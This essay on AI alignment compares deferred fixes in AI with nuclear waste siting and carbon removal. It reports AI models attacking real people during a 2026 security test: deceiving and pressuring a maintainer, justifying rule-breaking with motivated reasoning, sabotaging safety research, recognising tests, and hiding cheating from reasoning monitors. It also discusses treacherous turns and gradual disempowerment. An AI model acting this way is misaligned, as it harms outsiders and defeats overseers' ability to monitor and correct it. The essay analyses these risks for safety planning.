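A company that can notice a failed attempt, undo it and try again needs only one success. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* plan is of this kind. Retries are worth less than they appear to be, because the likeliest explanation for a failure is that the world is hard. After one failure, the planner's probability of an easy world should fall from 0.6 to about 0.14. After three, it should be about 0.002. This supports the exit built into Anthropic's plan and suggests using it early. (The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally good. A team that learns from each failure would do better, even in the hard world.)

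The same unknown fact has the opposite effect when several developers each build a superintelligence and any one misaligned system could cause a disaster, because every attempt then has to succeed. If one fact affects all ten of ten developers, the chance that they all succeed is about 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or 21%. Those odds are still bad, but they are about seventy times better than the 0.3% (0.56¹⁰) that comes from treating the attempts as independent. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk from many developers, although it understates the risk of relying on retries.

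### Where researchers put the difficulty

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Steam engines killed people in explosions for a long time before patient engineering made them reasonably safe. Apollo, the American Moon landing programme, took an enormous organised effort. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, has been unsolved since the early 1970s, and more money would not obviously help. Olah's diagram shows how different camps spread their probabilities along the scale. The curve for Anthropic peaks between steam engine and Apollo, with a second, smaller peak near impossible.

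Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, wrote in late 2025 that he still held roughly that view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says most current models are pretty well aligned. If the only remaining faults were ones people can easily detect, he would place alignment at the trivial or steam-engine end, because developers can see such faults, train them away and check that they are gone. But he thinks alignment could still be as hard as Apollo, and that researchers have little evidence to rule this out.

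His reason is that the successes so far come from the easy part of the problem. Overseeing a system smarter than its overseers is hard because they can't reliably tell whether its work is right. People could still review and understand what the models of 2025 were doing. The misaligned models that researchers had found were also poor at hiding their misalignment, and often wrote out their bad reasoning in full. In the two-world example, developers could fix visible faults in either world, so their success in fixing them hardly changes the odds.

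Hubinger also gave numbers. At the start of 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible sources of misalignment:

- Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, might produce a misaligned system by itself once models became large enough. He gave this 5–10%.
- Later training might accidentally favour a misaligned persona among the many characters that a model can imitate. He gave this 10–15%.
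- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might produce systems that seek resources and power because those help with almost any long-term goal. He gave this 20–25%.

By late 2025 he had lowered his risk estimate for pre-training to 1–5%, because much larger models had continued to behave as predictors. Personas had caused real trouble, but only in forms that people could easily spot. Training on long tasks still worried him most, and developers had done too little of it for anyone to learn much. The good news therefore concerned the risk he had considered smallest to begin with. Leike, whose growing optimism the first section described, works at the same company and gives more weight to how well recent models have behaved. They disagree mainly about how strongly good behaviour that people can check predicts how models behave when nobody can check.

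Another approach is to turn the marks on Olah's scale into amounts of work. Early in 2026 an alignment researcher asked several chatbots for rough estimates in person-years, and obtained these:

| Effort | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 |

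The researcher guessed that alignment was 10–20% done. If so, the whole job would take between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years, which is probably more than developing steam engines took and much less than Apollo took.

These numbers deserve little weight. The chatbots disagreed about how much AI safety work people had done, and the researcher could find no reason why. The guess that alignment is 10–20% done is a bigger problem, because it requires knowing how much work alignment will take in total, which is the question at issue. The comparison is still useful for understanding the scale. P versus NP sits beyond Apollo but has absorbed fewer person-years than steam-engine safety, so that part of the scale measures dependence on ideas nobody has had yet rather than labour. If alignment needs such an idea, the 10–20% estimate would mean very little, because much of the work so far may not count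 towards finding it.

The marks also describe how hard a problem is for a particular workforce. Mathematicians failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, until one of them worked on it with a sufficiently capable AI. Alignment bootstrapping, the plan to have AI do the alignment research, is a bet that alignment can be solved in the same way. It would improve the chances of finding whatever method exists without changing the problem profile.

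### Old wells in Kansas

Planners of waste repositories also faced facts that were settled before they started. In 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was preparing to turn an abandoned salt mine under the town of Lyons, Kansas, into the country's first repository for highly radioactive waste. *An “Atomic Garbage Dump” for Kansas* (Walker, 2006) describes how the plan failed.

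Salt looked ideal because it is dry and tends to seal its own cracks. Between 1965 and 1968, researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory lowered highly radioactive fuel into holes in the floor of the mine, about 300 metres underground, to see how the salt would respond to heat and radiation. The results were good, and in early 1970 they reported that "most of the major technical problems" of disposal in salt "have been resolved".

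They had learned much less about the Lyons site than about salt in general. William Hambleton, the director of the Kansas Geological Survey, wanted careful drilling at the site before anyone committed to it. In his account, the AEC believed it could solve problems through engineering "when and if they appear", while his staff thought safety had to come first.

In May 1971 the American Salt Corporation, which operated a mine nearby, told Oak Ridge that its workings might carry water towards the repository. The entrances to the two mines were about 550 metres apart. Water could also get in through oil and gas wells in the area. In July the company added that in 1965 it had pumped about 170,000 gallons of water (some 640,000 litres) into a well near Lyons and did not know where the water had gone. Hambleton compared the site to Swiss cheese. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansas nearly was waste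 site* reports that his deputy, Ernest Angino, later recalled hundreds of undocumented holes and doubted that the AEC had realised how many there were.

A 1971 project report, *RW Repository Project Technical Status*, lists the existing mine and the amount of information already available about the site among the reasons for choosing Lyons. Both came from a long history of digging in the area, which also left the holes that ruined the site. By early 1972 the AEC had nearly given up on it.

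The holes at Lyons already existed when the Oak Ridge researchers announced their results. Whether the site would keep water out was already settled in 1970, just as the Riemann hypothesis was already either true or false in 2025, though unproven. Later decisions could only affect how soon people learned the answer. The AEC mistakenly took a good answer about salt in general as a good answer about one mine. AI developers risk making the same mistake if they take success at aligning systems that people can check as evidence about systems that people can't check.

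### Water in Yucca Mountain

A critical question at Yucca Mountain was how much water moves down through the rock, since water could carry radioactive material out of the repository. The mountain gets only about 170 millimetres of rain a year. In *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, Flint, Flint and colleagues recount how scientists changed their minds about what happens to that rain.

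From the mid-1980s, most researchers studying the site thought that less than half a millimetre of water a year passed through the rock layer intended for the waste. They assumed that water could not flow through the cracks until the surrounding rock was saturated, and that layers higher up diverted most of it sideways. A 1992 safety assessment put the chance that the flow exceeded 3 millimetres a year at less than 1%. Within a few years, borehole temperatures and studies of water trapped in the mountain pointed to 5–10 millimetres a year for most of the repository.

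So the assessment had almost ruled out what later evidence supported. Knowledge did not improve steadily, either. The first detailed model, from 1983, had about 6 millimetres of water a year entering the mountain and running through the cracks. Flint and colleagues think it may have been closer to the view of 2000 than anything in between. When new surveys in the 1990s produced higher figures for the water entering the mountain, some modellers scaled them down, partly because their models could not handle so much water, but this did not change how much was actually soaking in.

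How quickly water could travel from the surface to the repository was an even harder question. Scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory found raised levels of chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine, in rock from tunnels inside the mountain. Nuclear tests in the Pacific had released a pulse of it. If the chlorine in the tunnels came from those tests, water had reached the depth of the repository in about 50 years, although the repository was supposed to contain radiation for at least 10,000. The US Geological Survey then drilled new samples and had another national laboratory analyse them, and they found no such pulse. Both groups of government scientists had direct access to the rock, but they could not settle whether the water had got there. They disagreed on how to take and interpret samples, so a university team began a third study, *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 At The Proposed Yucca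 Mountain Repository Horizon*.

Energy Department officials said their repository design would compensate for fast-moving water, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *UNLV scientists asked to study Yucca radioactivity*. The project's difficulty therefore depended on the design, which engineers could change, as well as the geology, and could not be determined by measuring the rock alone.

### How much room there is for carbon dioxide

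Many engineered methods of carbon removal need to store carbon dioxide underground. The amount of suitable rock is also already settled, but estimates of it differ widely. Carbon Brief's *How the role of carbon storage has been hugely overestimated* says estimates had grown over two decades to between 10,000 and 40,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Gidden, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage*, arrived at a much lower figure. They began with about 11,800 billion tonnes of potential storage in the world's sedimentary basins. They then excluded places where they thought storage would be too risky or impractical, such as very deep rock, deep water, earthquake zones, protected areas, the polar regions and land near large populations. That left 1,460 billion tonnes, with a range of 1,290 to 2,710 billion. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon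 dioxide changes the temperature by about 0.45°C, so if people used all of that space for carbon removal, they could reverse at most

1.46 × 0.45 ≈ 0.7°C

of warming. Any space that goes to gas captured from power stations and factories reduces this further.

Imperial College London's *Energy Transition Commentary*, by seven professors, calls the exclusions a "subjective filtering process" and says that earlier assessments already allowed for the main physical limits. Jon Gibbins of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study of limits to underground carbon storage*, pointed to existing projects that break the proposed limits. The central estimate leaves out rock deeper than 2,500 metres, but a Canadian project has stored 620,000 tonnes of CO2 at about 3,300 metres. It also leaves out sites under more than 300 metres of water, but Brazilian oil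 fields under about 2,000 metres took in over 10 million tonnes in 2024. Gibbins thinks more realistic limits would at least double the total.

The critics are right that the figure is partly a judgement. The volume of porous rock under a city is a fact, but how close to a city anyone should inject carbon dioxide depends on how much risk people will accept. Gidden and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their limit "prudent", but it is easy to forget once people start using the number. IAMC's *Exceeding prudent limit for geological carbon storage*, part of a set of criteria for judging climate scenarios, already treats more than 1,460 billion tonnes of storage by 2100 as a reason for high concern.

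Even the lower estimate leaves room to store the largest amounts of carbon in the previous section's 1.5°C pathways, which by 2100 are 780 billion tonnes from bioenergy with capture and 310 billion from direct air capture. Imperial College London expects construction speed to be the main constraint over the next 25 to 50 years. For carbon removal, then, storage space exists and the doubt is about whether anyone will build enough in time, while AI developers have to worry about all three claims at the start of this section.

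### How much of the difficulty people choose

Nuclear waste disposal and carbon removal therefore depended on settled facts, just as alignment does. One could also object that some of alignment's difficulty is not yet settled, because it depends on what companies decide to build.

Hubinger's own estimates support this. The risk he considers largest arises from heavy training on long tasks in the real world. Developers have a strong incentive to do this training, since a system that can run a business is worth a lot of money, but they could choose to do less of it. In an earlier essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith suggests that large numbers of fast AI agents only somewhat smarter than people might provide many of the benefits of superintelligence, probably more safely. He still defines the alignment problem in terms of superintelligent agents, because he thinks companies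 are on the way to building them.

Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work, distinguishes several kinds of difficulty. Some problems are easy for a team that foresees them but dangerous for one that doesn't, because early fixes stop working later. Others only require extra effort, but that effort takes time, so a careless rival that skips it gets ahead. There may also be problems that no realistic effort would solve, and designers would have to avoid the kinds of system that raise them. How hard alignment is in practice therefore depends on foresight, competition and design, as well as on technical facts.

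This objection is correct about what people can influence, but it does not show that the underlying facts are open. What it would take to align each possible kind of AI system is already fixed, though developers can choose which kind to build. "Alignment is hard" therefore means that alignment is hard for the systems we are on course to build, and we could build different ones. Likewise, the AEC could have chosen a repository site other than Lyons, though it could not make Lyons watertight by wanting it to be.

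Developing AI faster makes researchers less likely to find an alignment method in time, even if one exists. If a company develops superintelligence in three years instead of ten, the method for aligning it is no harder to carry out, but researchers have seven fewer years to find it.

So a company can't excuse its risks by treating the difficulty of alignment as outside its control. It may not know how hard its system will be to align, but it chose what kind of system to build. Competition limits its options but doesn't force it to choose the kind in the table that is hardest to align.

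### Shared facts and local ones

Alignment, nuclear waste repositories and carbon removal all depend on settled facts that planners did not know. In all three, later choices determine which of those facts matter and what people do about them. The distinction as first stated, that alignment's difficulty is already fixed while the success of a repository or of carbon removal depends on future choices, is therefore wrong.

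A narrower difference is how widely one fact applies. The geology of a repository site is local. Lyons failed because of holes around Lyons, and the Kansas Geological Survey called it the "poorest choice" of seven possible areas in the state. Wet rock in Nevada is not evidence about the bedrock of Finland. As far as geology goes, another site is close to an independent attempt, so retries are about as reassuring as they look. The world's storage space for carbon dioxide is more of a shared limit, but if there is half as much as people hoped, they can still store half as much gas.

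The leading AI developers, by contrast, train broadly similar systems in similar ways. If such systems are hard to align, they are probably hard for every developer, so a fourth company's attempt offers little protection after three have failed. The closest equivalent to trying another waste site would be trying a different kind of system, which could be easier or harder to align.

The earlier planners also had a better idea of what to look for. Hambleton could ask for drilling before anyone put waste in the mine because he knew that water was the danger and that old wells could let it in. With superintelligence, nobody knows which measurement on a weaker system would reveal the corresponding fault. Hubinger proposes deliberately building small misaligned models and practising on them, since researchers who put a fault in know what they should find. He wants to do this next for training on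 long tasks, before ordinary development produces the problem by accident. However, a superintelligence may differ from models built for this purpose.

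## Would a failed assumption show itself gradually?

A planner who relies on a future fix can survive being wrong if the mistake shows early enough to correct. If carbon removal failed, the failure would show over decades as temperatures kept rising. Some argue that a failure to solve alignment might go unnoticed until it was too late to correct. Whether they are right depends on what signs of failure people could see before then.

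### Three things to watch

With carbon dioxide, people can watch the hazard grow, the harm occur, and the fix fall behind schedule. Scientists have measured the gas in the air above Hawaii since 1958, and the concentration has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. Thermometers record the warming. Anyone can compare the tonnes of carbon removal in a scenario with the tonnes actually removed.

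A simple rule connects the hazard to the harm. Warming is nearly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted:

warming ≈ 0.45°C × (total emissions ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes).

The relation is close to a straight line because several effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But as emissions mount, the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of them, so more of each new tonne stays in the air, and the deep ocean gradually takes up less of the heat. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considers anything from 0.27 to 0.63°C likely for the multiplier. People emitted about 2,400 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, for which the formula gives 1.08°C, and the IPCC's estimate of human-caused warming for the 2010s is 1.07°C. (The match is partly luck, since the warming from other gases and the cooling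 from air pollution happened to be of similar size.)

The extra warming from a shortfall in carbon removal is roughly proportional to the size of the shortfall. If removal falls short by 100 billion tonnes, the world ends up about 0.045°C warmer than planned, and a shortfall ten times as large adds about 0.45°C. Governments could notice the smaller shortfall long before it grew to the larger one.

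People can count the tonnes of spent nuclear fuel and the years by which a repository is late, although the fuel has done little visible harm in its storage pools and casks. For AI alignment, the size of the unsolved problem, the delay in solving it, and any resulting harm are all harder to see.

| | Hazard growing | Harm occurring | Fix falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | In parts per million | As warming and its effects | In tonnes not removed |
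| Spent fuel | In tonnes stored | Little so far | In missed opening dates |
| AI | Partly, in tests of ability | Partly, in reported incidents | Mostly by expert judgement |

Tests show AI systems becoming more capable, but they don't show clearly when a system becomes dangerous. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. The evaluation group METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. By contrast, scientists can readily measure whether atmospheric carbon dioxide has passed 420 parts per million.

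The last column matters most for a deferred fix, and AI has no unit there. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that alignment isn't ready for full-speed scaling. He is warning that the fix is late, but he can't say by how much.

### ExxonMobil's promise

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Alexander, 2023) compares OpenAI to an oil company. OpenAI had published a statement promising great care as its systems approached human-level ability. Alexander asks readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased, but then wonder whether climate change becomes a threat at any single moment, whether that moment has already passed, and what the company will do until then. The worry is that ExxonMobil will keep pumping oil while it waits for a final proof that never comes.

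He then considers an objection on OpenAI's behalf. Any warming is harmful and more is worse, whereas AI becomes dangerous only at some particular point. GPT-3, an early language model, hurt nobody, so a company could reasonably build harmless chatbots now and start worrying later.

Alexander replies that harmless systems still reduce the time left to solve alignment. In 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043, which gave alignment researchers about twenty years. After OpenAI's advances, they expected it in 2031, which left eight, though Alexander suspected that they had overreacted. A chatbot that harms no users can therefore still do damage by bringing dangerous systems closer without bringing a solution closer.

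One of his readers still found the comparison unfair, arguing that oil companies do harm by carrying on as usual, whereas OpenAI had used up time but had not yet risked killing everyone. In the reader's view, it makes sense to be relaxed now and careful later if business as usual is dangerous only in the future. The reader thought that OpenAI's research would become truly dangerous at some point, and that its staff would probably recognise this and change course.

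The reader is right that using up research time is a lesser wrong than poisoning the air. It is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how much later the dangerous systems would have come without OpenAI. But the whole argument depends on the words "probably recognise this". Alexander thought that OpenAI's promises would mean more with a definite trigger, like an oil company being legally bound to change its ways when warming passes 1.5°C. That promise works because warming can be measured with thermometers, whereas a promise to become careful when AI becomes dangerous works only if somebody can tell when that has happened.

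Alexander also describes an opposing argument, which he calls the fire alarm. It holds that an AI will at some point do something frightening but survivable, and that the public and governments will then take the risk seriously. On this view, it would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before, so a developer can help by producing such failures sooner. The plan works only if early failures occur, and Alexander was sceptical because it also requires governments and companies to respond well to them.

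### Why good behaviour might not last

Suppose that a system has a goal its developers don't share, and that it can predict how they would respond if they found out. Behaving well gets it a modest amount of what it is after, worth *C*. Misbehaving successfully would get it much more, worth *G*. If it tries and fails, the developers retrain it and it gets nothing. With a probability *q* of success, misbehaving pays only if

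*qG* > *C*, which is the same as *q* > *C* / *G*.

If *G* is ten times *C*, the system should behave perfectly as long as *q*, its chance of success, is below 0.1. Its abilities might improve steadily, raising *q* from 0.01 to 0.05 and then to 0.09, and its developers would see the same good behaviour each time. At 0.11 it would start to misbehave, so a gradual change in its abilities would cause an abrupt change in its behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

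The argument holds only if the system has a goal that lasts across many situations, understands its position, and judges *q* well. A system that overestimates its chances will act too early and reveal the problem. Developers run millions of copies of their models on very different tasks, so even a rare misjudgement should show up somewhere. This is a good reason to expect some warning. However, developers correct the faults they notice, so a fall in visible faults may mean that the system has become safer or only that the remaining faults are harder to see.

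A system can also fail unexpectedly without having planned to wait. It may behave well in every kind of situation covered by training and testing, then badly in a new kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes this "context-dependent" misalignment from pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour everywhere. The report also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow as a limitation of its assessment. To observers, a context-dependent failure looks much like a treacherous turn.

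### How much a clean record is worth

Bayes' rule lets a planner compare the evidence from the two bets. Suppose the planner initially assigns a 0.3 probability that a bet is failing, which for AI means that the systems are misaligned. The numbers here are invented, and their relative sizes matter more than their exact values.

A company tests its systems and finds nothing wrong. An aligned system would produce such a clean record with probability 0.95, since testers sometimes raise false alarms. A misaligned system that mostly behaves well would produce one with probability 0.8. The chance that the systems are misaligned becomes

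(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.905 ≈ 0.27.

After all that testing, the planner is only slightly less worried than before.

Now suppose that the bet is on carbon removal, and that measurements show far less removal than the plan needs by this date. That would happen with probability 0.9 if the bet is failing and 0.02 if it is on track. The chance of failure becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.27 / 0.284 ≈ 0.95.

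It is slightly unfair to compare good news about one bet with bad news about the other, so the table gives all four results.

| Chance that the bet is failing, starting from 0.3 | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, judged by the systems' record | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Carbon removal, judged by tonnes removed | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Measuring the tonnes of carbon removed gives a planner strong evidence about whether removal is working or failing. With AI systems, bad behaviour is fairly strong evidence of an alignment problem, but good behaviour is weak evidence that there is none.

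More testing gives limited reassurance. Lowering the planner's probability of misalignment from 0.3 to below 0.05 would take 13 clean records in a row, and only if the records were independent. A system that can recognise tests may pass all 13 for the same reason. The probability of a clean record from a misaligned system then rises from 0.8 towards 0.95, the point at which a clean record is no evidence of alignment.

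The example also shows where optimists and pessimists disagree. Someone who thinks misaligned systems are bad at hiding their misbehavior might lower the chance that such a system has a clean record from 0.8 to 0.2. A clean record would then reduce the chance of misalignment from 0.3 to about 0.08. Leike's optimism and Hubinger's caution about the same well-behaved models differ in roughly this way. To decide between them, we would want to know how often real systems misbehave openly and how often they do so unnoticed.

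### The July 2026 incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally produced some unusually direct evidence. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them, in 122 runs across seven models. It left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do.

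On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

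Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed.

This failure was visible, which counts against the idea that AI will give no warning, but it nearly went unnoticed. The activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the exercise as it ran. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, a tester who stopped after three would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

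AISI then investigated why it had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

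With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Someone who checked the model's alignment by asking it questions would have got the right answers but learned little about what it would do.

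The model often justified itself by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid, such as inferring that the project's owner must be an AI because the project had a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Every invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had no access to the training and call their evidence for this cause indirect.

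When Anthropic separately replayed the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Mythos 5 was trying to finish the job it had been given, and it acted conspicuously, unlike a system waiting for a chance to pursue a hidden goal. The incident is evidence of a fault in how the model weighs other people's interests against its task, and much weaker evidence of a hidden goal. The test conditions also matter, because testers who turn off the filters and set a nearly impossible task will see more bad behaviour even from a fairly well-aligned model. The jump to 0.63 in the table would therefore be too large a response to this one event.

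### Two clean records

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the incident was a fluke by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counting how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models tried in 0.3% to 8% of samples, and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never tried.

The two perfect scores have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning. Its record was clean largely because it couldn't see how to carry out an attack, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is what its developers want. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which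 raised that possibility in only 2% of samples. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much the newer models had become better behaved and how much they had become better at recognising tests.

Bad results are also ambiguous. In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it received were made up. Attacking a target that a model correctly believes is fictional is less alarming than attacking a person. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's separate study of that model, accepts that this awareness may have driven some of the behaviour, but still calls the behaviour concerning because the model often reasoned about the limits of its task and then broke them.

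In the earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and confirmed no cases. UK AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview continued with sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, and was significantly more likely to produce output that misled people about its reasoning. The newer Opus 4.7 did not seem to behave this way. Unlike the temperature record, these results get worse and better from one model to the next, with no steady trend for a planner to extrapolate.

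### Failures that nobody saw at the time

An AI failure can be fully recorded in writing and still go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected the exercises to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth case, from January 2026, in August while collecting material to share with METR.

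The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such failures are rare, but Claude may not always detect them. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitoring of completed transcripts would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In the AISI case, by contrast, Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

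Checks before release have also missed problems. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff wider use of Mythos Preview as an agent, but long tasks on connected systems are difficult to imitate in a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored use inside the company.

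Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act, and training on that reasoning can make it less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a second model flagged a stated intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model largely stopped stating such intentions but kept cheating. A developer watching only the reasoning would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to train hard against what models write in their reasoning.

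The experiment is a small, controlled example of a misleading sign of progress. Training that penalized the model for talking about cheating was enough to produce it, and the model didn't need a long-term plan. The experiment also shows that the problem can be caught, since the researchers could detect cheating in the model's actions as well as its writing.

Anthropic has tried to combine evidence of this kind for its own models. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This increase in a company's own estimate of the danger is the kind of gradual warning that AI is said to lack.

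METR's outside check on that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had less access to information than Anthropic has since announced for outside evaluators, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it redacted nothing.

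Anthropic's arguments for the "low" rating include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its record so far is little evidence of its alignment, and the reassurance weakens as later models become more capable. A planner who wanted to extend the "low" rating to future models would need to know how much it depends on each claim.

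### Where carbon and nuclear waste hide their failures

The effects of carbon dioxide can also be delayed or hidden. A tonne emitted today has its greatest effect on temperature in about ten years. Air pollution has masked some of the warming by reflecting sunlight, and that warming appears as countries clean up their air. Ice responds far more slowly. The IPCC expects the sea to rise by two to three metres over the next two thousand years even if warming stops at 1.5°C, so people can commit their descendants to losing a coastline long before the water reaches it.

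Warming may also cross a tipping point, a level beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), David Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet at about 1.5°C, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C. The world has already warmed by more than 0.8°C, so it may have crossed the threshold. People might not know if it had, because the ice would take roughly 1,000 to 15,000 years to melt. Carbon removal that arrived fifty years late could bring the temperature back down as planned and still fail to save the ice.

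Parts of the climate also have thresholds, so Alexander's imagined defender of OpenAI was too quick to describe warming as continuously bad and AI as bad only past a point. The difference is that with the climate, people can tell from the general rise in temperature that they are approaching a threshold, even if they can't say exactly where it is.

A failure in a repository can go unnoticed for even longer. If a copper canister at Onkalo failed after 500 years, radioactive material would have to pass through clay and 400 metres of rock before reaching anyone. That might take many more centuries, and there may be no one taking measurements. Even people alive when a failure happens can be slow to find out. Germany put about 126,000 drums of low- and medium-level waste in an old salt mine called Asse. Salt water was seeping in by 1988, but most Germans learned only in 2008 that some of the brine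 in the mine was radioactive.

AI compares quite well with nuclear waste in how soon visible harm is discovered. AI companies and testers found several serious failures within days or months, while nuclear engineers must rely on models of how copper and clay will behave over periods longer than recorded history. But copper corrodes in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so engineers can heat it, soak it and expect the results to carry over. That assumption fails for AI models that can detect when they are being tested, and training against visible faults can also undermine it, as OpenAI's experiment showed. This difference between AI and the older cases is better supported than the claim that AI will fail without warning.

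A visible failure does not necessarily make people respond. The American nuclear waste repository publicly fell further behind schedule for thirty years, and regulators kept licensing reactors. Climate modellers published the gap in tonnes between planned and actual carbon removal, and emissions stayed near record levels. If decision-makers ignored gradual warnings in both cases, gradual warnings about AI might not change much by themselves. The July 2026 incident did lead AISI to restrict internet access and plan live monitoring of its tests. But AISI is a safety institute that was correcting its own mistake, and the changes cost far less than delaying a product would.

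### Losing influence slowly

Some researchers think the worst AI outcome could itself be gradual. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how people might lose control of their future without any system seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives ordinary people bargaining power that doesn't depend on the law.

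As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people, firms and states need them less. A firm that replaces its staff has less reason to care what workers want. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' prosperity and consent. These losses of influence reinforce one another, because those who gain economically can shape the law, which then favours further replacement. Competition puts any firm or country that holds back at a disadvantage. This can happen without deception or a treacherous turn, and each step may look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

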